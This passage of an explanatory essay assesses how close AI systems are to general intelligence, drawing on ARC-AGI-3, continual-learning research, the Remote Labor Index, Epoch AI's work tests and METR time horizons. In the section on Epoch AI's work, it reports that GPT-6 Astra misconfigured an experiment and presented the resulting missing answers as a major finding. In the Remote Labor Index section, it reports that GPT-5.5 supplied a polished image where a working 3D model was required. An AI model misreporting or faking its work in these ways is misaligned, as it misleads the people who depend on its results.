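| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | Did not finish | 0% | 3 |

The game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) ÷ 6, or 25%. The total score is the average of all the game scores. A system can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, which can make up for slow play on another level, but its total score cannot exceed 100%.

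Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The baseline is also stricter than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above the human average in the study.

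Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so the test measures how much experience of a game a system needs, not how much computing power it uses.

### Why the models of early 2026 failed

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. On games with six levels, a system would score 0.43% by completing the first level of one game in eleven at human speed and no other levels.

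ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models. Most often, a model identified what an action did but did not work out what the action was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then wasted moves testing for features that did not exist. This is close to what the second premise of the argument predicts, because the models applied familiar patterns when they needed to learn a new one.

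A model could complete a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept to a version of its original theory and never recovered.

The harness probably caused some of the trouble. In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8%. It found that the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move but kept its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the board has 4,096 squares, so at most 42 pictures fit, and the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

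OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that such settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and anyone can use them, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

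Memory does not explain the whole gap between Sol and the average human tester, since Sol still scored lower with both settings on. OpenAI did not report how the settings would have affected GPT-5.5, so the harness's effect on that model's 0.43% score is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

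| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored over 96% even without extra reasoning. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game so far. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, perhaps because the model had to work out the situation again at each move.

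At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need much more exploration than a person. Once models understand how a game works, they tend to play about as efficiently as people.

The comparison with people has a weakness. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game and earned a bonus for finishing it, so they had good reason to press keys and see what happened, whereas Astra could study the board at length before each move. Astra needed less experience than people did, but it cost more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

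Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, rules and plans. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours. In other notes it recorded which square to click for each operation, or where the player stood and which way it faced.

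These notes describe a game's objects and what a player can do to them, which is what a world model of the game should contain. Astra had to rely largely on these notes because the Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning. The transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions well without applying the law behind them. Astra could not have succeeded in the same way, since it had to use the rules it inferred to choose moves on new levels.

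In another test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened in the game. The testers had no such tools, so this result is weaker evidence of how Astra compares with people.

### What each harness measures

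The Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built, which is closer to how customers use the model.

The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people in one respect. Human players remember the reasoning behind their last move without writing it down. Under the Standard harness, a model is like someone who forgets their thoughts after every move and has to rely on notes, and few people would play well that way. However, a customer who buys access to the model alone does not automatically get the system that scored 99.9%.

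The two kinds of score should not be mixed, because the gap between the models would then include the effect of the harness. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in which TNW acknowledged having made the same comparison. When both models kept their reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%. Sol's 38.3% is from the easier public games, so the real gap was probably larger. Astra did much better than Sol under either setup.

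A harness built specially for these games raises a different problem, because some of the intelligence may be the designer's. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. The paper reports about 99% with two Claude models. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Both results are for the public games, which anyone can study in advance. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human players' moves.

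Special harnesses can also work very unevenly across games. Researchers at Duke University built one using three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but left it at 0% on a fifth. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that such harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. The result also shows that an early 2026 model could read the board and play at least one of these games well, given the right support.

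### Later models

The newest scores, which Faisal reports from the foundation's announcement of 4 December 2026, show the same pattern.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness, 81.2%. The best score on that harness was 0.5% about eight months earlier, so better memory settings cannot account for most of the progress.

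Much smaller systems also do well. The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access. The agent tried short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and its files. However, Frieder designed the system for this contest, and one submission used weights from extra reinforcement learning. The result suggests that the games no longer require an enormous model, but it is weaker evidence that a small model can learn anything a person can.

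### How far the result extends

Astra's success is strong evidence against the claim that generative models cannot learn an unfamiliar task by exploring it. The best models of late 2025 were good at inferring rules from examples in invented programming languages, but much worse at choosing their own experiments. ARC-AGI-3 provides no examples, yet Astra needed fewer moves than most successful players. The failures of spring 2026 lasted only a few months, although they had looked like a basic limit of systems that learn from existing data.

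The games may not have been truly new to the systems. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Keeping games private makes this harder, but practice on other puzzle games could still help. The number of actions also leaves out what a system learned before the test, although Chollet's definition counts prior learning against a system.

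The games are also much simpler than most of what people have to learn. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn what a key does from a single observation. A shopkeeper who lowers a price and sells more the next day cannot be sure the price was the reason. Each game has a fixed goal, and the player can tell when a level is complete. Someone learning to run a shop has to decide what to aim for, and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Most of the games take people less than ten minutes, so this kind of test does not show whether a system keeps a skill for later use.

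ARC Prize makes a similar point about determinism and fixed goals, and says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal writes that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. This gap is close to what remains of the second premise after the mathematical results of 2026. Invention will be harder to test than learning a game, because the designers will have to create tasks that require a new idea and recognise one when a system produces it.

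## Lasting learning, learning from little data, and proposed new designs

A system can win the games in ARC-AGI-3 without keeping anything it learns, but in most jobs people do better if they build on what they learned last month. This difference matters for the argument's fourth premise, that general intelligence needs something generative models lack. The fourth premise no longer follows from the others, because the second has failed for the best systems, but it could still be true for another reason. Critics most often name two gaps, lasting learning and learning from little data.

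In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue that instruction tuning and training on human preferences only refine the behaviour of a token predictor. They argue that scaling cannot supply persistent memory, causal reasoning or goal-directed behaviour, because the limits are in the architecture. They were writing about models such as GPT-4.5. A system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plans with them has at least some causal reasoning and pursues a goal, so their claims about those two abilities have held up poorly. Their claim about memory has held up better.

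### Why new training overwrites old skills

Continual learning means improving lastingly from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. The obvious method is to keep training the model's weights on whatever it encounters. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages skills the model already had.

A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *ax* + *by*. Both weights, *a* and *b*, are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 for (1, 0). Only *a* affects that answer, so training raises *a* to 3, and the model now wrongly answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone does not change *b*.

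In a large network, thousands of skills share the same weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 new facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular alternative that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, the score still fell by 71%.

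The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new. In the two-weight model, training on both questions together would lead to weights of 3 and −1. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which models with up to 10 billion weights absorbed new collections of text with almost no loss, helped by a small amount of replay. That suits a company that updates its model every few months, but works much less well for a model that should learn from each working day, because the material to replay keeps growing. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or give each task its own weights.

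Lin and colleagues tried a version of the last idea. They gave their model a table of a million memory slots, and each token uses only a tiny fraction of them. For each new fact, training changed only the 500 slots used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its score on the general questions fell by only 11%. This is a large improvement, but the model was small and was learning facts rather than skills.

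The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models taught new tasks by reinforcement learning lost little of their ability on old ones, while models trained to the same standard by supervised fine-tuning lost far more. One experiment shows why. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Supervised training pushed the network towards whichever correct answers the researchers had picked. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers that the network already tended to give, so the network changed less. When the researchers picked the answers that required the least change, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning.

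Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, reply that the earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably met similar tasks in pretraining. They trained models on a series of newer tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They also object that Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a model's answers changed on the new task, whereas the damage comes from changes in its answers on old tasks. The results are compatible, because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning and still cause too much over a varied sequence of tasks.

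Some of the measured loss may be less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned model sometimes keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the old task, and that the model can recover.

A few systems already learn this way in practice. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. This approach cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods, but predicting when machines need maintenance is a narrow task. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains its coding model on interactions with real users and can produce a new version every five hours. It trained its autocomplete model in a similar way, and reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This is lasting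 learning by a commercial generative model, but the model learns what suits users in general, whereas an employee also learns the habits of a particular office.

### Memory outside the weights

Most commercial systems leave the model's weights unchanged and store experience as text. The harness can keep the whole history in the context window, have the model write notes, or save everything and retrieve the passages that seem relevant. Models can also save and reuse programs they have written. OpenAI's programming harness for GPT-6 Astra combines notes with search.

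An advantage of text is that adding a note cannot damage an old skill. But a system has to find the right note at the right time, and some skills, such as wine tasting, are hard to write down well enough for a novice to learn them from notes.

Many tests of memory give a system a history and then ask questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this measures access to information and usually cannot show whether the system gained a new ability. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks designed to measure improvement directly. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and inconsistent formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database changes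 and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks for two models.

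| Memory method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Automatic retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2% | Not reported |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | Not reported |

The best system scored 25.4%, simply by keeping everything in context. Systems often repeated early mistakes despite feedback, or relied on outdated knowledge. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, although retrieval did equally well with GPT-5.4. The test also favours plain context because each task has only tens of problems, whereas a year of work would not fit in any current context window.

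These results come from models of early 2026 and compare systems with one another rather than with people. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's later Claude Fable did better on it than Opus or Sonnet.

### Practice at an obscure board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) tested whether models improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. They tried few of the available decks and kept making the same tactical mistake. The game punishes errors with "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random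 play took 3.5. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

That conclusion soon needed revising. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a learning score as how many more objectives a model achieves after eight practice games than with no practice. In July the scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had scored five in one setting, and other leading models had scored two or three. Astra completed all 21 objectives in more than half its attempts by exploiting an overpowered card that the best human player had also exploited. Epoch AI then banned the card.

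The models learned all this through notes and summaries, with no change to their weights. Epoch AI also tried giving models 16 practice games, but dropped these longer runs because they added little. People can need dozens of games to master *Earthborne Rangers*. An outside audit found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Current systems therefore learn from practice, but it is unclear whether they keep improving for as long as people do.

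### How much children hear and models read

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. They round this up to 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, around 120,000 times as many. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have.

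The ratio exaggerates the gap in some ways. Llama also learned law, medicine, programming and several languages, which together are far more than any 12-year-old knows. The winning models in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, were trained on 100 million words and beat some models trained on trillions. But the tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, and the winners were trained on the same text many times.

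Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. However, children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so visual data cannot explain most of the difference.

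Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but is less promising than one who does well after 100 hours. He later added that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but something important would still be missing.

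One reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so it does not learn to stand from scratch. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, has described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, and on that view the fair comparison is between a child and a model that has finished pretraining. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how quickly people learn to see and move, but doubts that it explains how quickly they learn mathematics or programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

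The human genome is also too small for evolution to have handed down anything like the detailed knowledge in a pretrained model. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which come to about 775 megabytes at two bits each. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, more than 2,500 times as much. Evolution could have handed down an excellent way of learning, but developers would still have to find an equivalent.

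Pretraining may already have produced a partial one. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve unfamiliar games. This result came ten months after Sutskever's interview and counts against his claim, at least for short tasks with clear rules. A system can therefore need enormous amounts of data for pretraining and then learn some new things quickly. But what it learns quickly stays in its context, and moving it into the weights still takes many more examples.

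### Predicting representations

Several researchers propose different designs to close these gaps. LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In training, the system is given one part of a video and has to predict a hidden part. An encoder turns each part into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor predicts the representation of the hidden part, whereas a generative model predicts the hidden part itself.

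| Design | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Generative model | −log p(*y* given *x*) |
| JEPA | (distance between P(E(*x*)) and E′(*y*))² |

E′ is usually a slowly updated copy of E. If the video shows a car passing a tree on a windy day, the generative objective penalises errors about every leaf, although nobody could predict how the leaves move. The JEPA objective lets the encoder ignore the leaves and keep the car's position. It also permits a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation, so the error is always zero. Researchers prevent this by updating E′ separately from the rest of the network, or by adding a term that forces representations to vary.

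Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) provides some of the best evidence for the design. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that were new to it then used it to plan, and they picked up unfamiliar objects and placed them correctly in 65% to 80% of attempts. Researchers recovered a relation close to Kepler's third law from JEPA-Anything, which is more limited evidence that such systems can learn physical regularities.

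Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that adapting quickly requires strong assumptions about the world, and that self-supervised learning and world models can provide them. Self-supervised learning means learning from data without human labels, which language models also do when they predict the next token. The argument therefore supports having a good world model more than any particular way of training one. The orbit experiment showed that accurate prediction does not guarantee a good world model, but training a JEPA does not guarantee one either, because its encoder may discard a small detail that matters, such as a warning light. LeCun's case would be much weaker if generative video models with the same data and computing power controlled robots as well as JEPAs do.

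### Searching for programs

François Chollet proposes that a system should learn a new task by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples, using a neural network to guide the search. A program can capture an exact rule from two or three examples, but there are too many possible programs to try them all. With 50 basic operations, there are about 16 billion programs of six steps. If the network narrows each step to three likely operations, only 729 remain.

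In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to select among them. This method scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly. Because GPT-4o is a generative model, the result supports adding search to such models rather than replacing them.

Nim shows where exact rules help. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. A player who leaves an even number in every column can always win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The rule takes one line of code, but changing a heap by a single counter can reverse who is winning, so positions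 that look alike may have opposite values. Queen Mary University of London describes research in which heavily trained game-playing agents still missed the best moves, and came closer to random guessing as the board grew. The researchers suggest that abstract or hybrid representations may help.

Reasoning models have succeeded on ARC-AGI without a separate program search, which seems to count against Chollet's proposal. But he has suggested that OpenAI's o3 was in effect searching through programs written in natural language. If any long chain of reasoning counts as program search, the proposal becomes almost impossible to refute. A clearer prediction would be that systems with an explicit search learn new rules from fewer examples than reasoning models using the same amount of computation.

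### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out another approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations, over years if necessary. Rewards would come from measurable results in the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health agent, for instance, might learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton argue that human raters do not recognise ideas better than their own, and so cannot reward them.

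AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the classic success. It started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

Both systems had perfect rules and quick, reliable feedback on every attempt. A health agent has neither, and it cannot go back and try again after a mistake. Learning from a continuous stream also brings back catastrophic forgetting, so this proposal needs a solution to continual learning more than the others do. The main test is whether such agents can become broadly capable without first learning from human text. If they always need a pretrained model as a starting point, learning from experience supplements generative training rather than replacing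 it.

### Whether scaling is enough

The opposing view is that developers can reach general intelligence by continuing to scale generative models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This approach has produced by far the broadest results, including most of the successes in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games that overturned earlier conclusions. Newer models' improvement at *Earthborne Rangers* is especially relevant because they began to learn from practice without a fundamentally new design.

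Scaling would look insufficient if the gap stayed the same while everything else improved. For example, models two generations after Astra might still stop learning after ten games, or a system with a year's notes on one workplace might do hardly better than a new copy given the staff handbook. A few months of progress at one board game cannot settle the question.

Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on what the missing "something" is. If a memory file, a program search or reinforcement learning counts, general intelligence probably does need more than a bare text predictor, but developers already add all of these to generative models. If the premise means that developers must replace generative training, the evidence does not support it, since no alternative has come close to the breadth of generative models. Lasting learning is the best candidate for a real gap, and it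 may require new ways of updating weights. Data efficiency matters less under most definitions of AGI, though it is central to Chollet's.

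## Performance on paid work and consistency on simple questions

A system could learn slowly, remember nothing from one day to the next and still do most jobs well. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so by that definition the quality of the work matters more than how the system learned to do it. Researchers have tested AI agents on long professional projects and have asked models very easy questions many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ceiling of a model's performance, what it can do at least once in several tries, from the floor, what it gets right every time, and an employer needs to know both.

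### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the longest took more than 100.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

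| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months. The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

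Some of the rise is due to better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But the models clearly improved too. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

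Many of the early failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July the faults were often harder to see. When asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

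That kind of fault makes automatic grading unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human graders'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people passed 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are especially bad at operating such software. Training a model on this judge's verdicts would therefore reward some fakes, which doesn't happen with formally checked proofs.

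Human grading has limits too. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but graders will often agree by chance when nearly every deliverable fails. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. The researchers did re-check every deliverable that the graders had accepted. The agreement rate will be more informative now that the best agent passes about four projects in ten.

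The index compares AI with specialists in fields such as architecture, audio mixing and game design. No single person could match them all, so an ordinary professional would probably score far below 41.3% across the whole set. But the index leaves out much of what makes jobs difficult. It excludes work that requires client contact or teamwork, and the brief contains everything the agent needs. The projects also lean heavily towards visual and audio work, because graders must be able to judge the result by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a very high score would mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, but would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

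### Epoch AI's own work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to include more of that difficulty by testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. It grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means it would be willing to automate the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round, in November, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. These two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and are roughly level there, so the index doesn't reflect the large difference in how well they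 do this kind of work.

The models did better when the task was clearly defined. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, but it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about what those models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's charts but still produced a cluttered one, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

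Hong found similar weaknesses in November. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which helps explain why they stopped so early. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a lower standard than the one for employees.

A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because the remaining faults may be in the hardest parts and someone has to find them before fixing them. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a more extreme case on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from long office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts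 and data files to search. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues did remove a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Because of this selection, the remaining tasks are ones that AI cannot yet do. They also come from a single organisation with high standards for research, so the results may not generalise well to work such as customer service or bookkeeping.

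### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length of the task is two hours. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve can be written as:

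probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

A larger *k* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Press reports in September 2026 gave GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.6. Someone who can accept failure half the time can therefore give Astra tasks ten times as long as someone who can accept only one failure in five. Extending the curve to 99% would give a task of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement, since even a perfect agent could not score above 99% if 1% of the tasks were impossible.

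In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's tasks have not kept up with this growth, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Astra's figure of 12 hours is close enough to the limit that it is best treated as approximate.

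The comparison is with people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often finish much faster, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in 12 hours. Nearly all the tasks involve computing and have results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

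The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether the time a task takes a person is a good measure of difficulty elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time. A single time horizon for all remote work would therefore be misleading.

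### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people should find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

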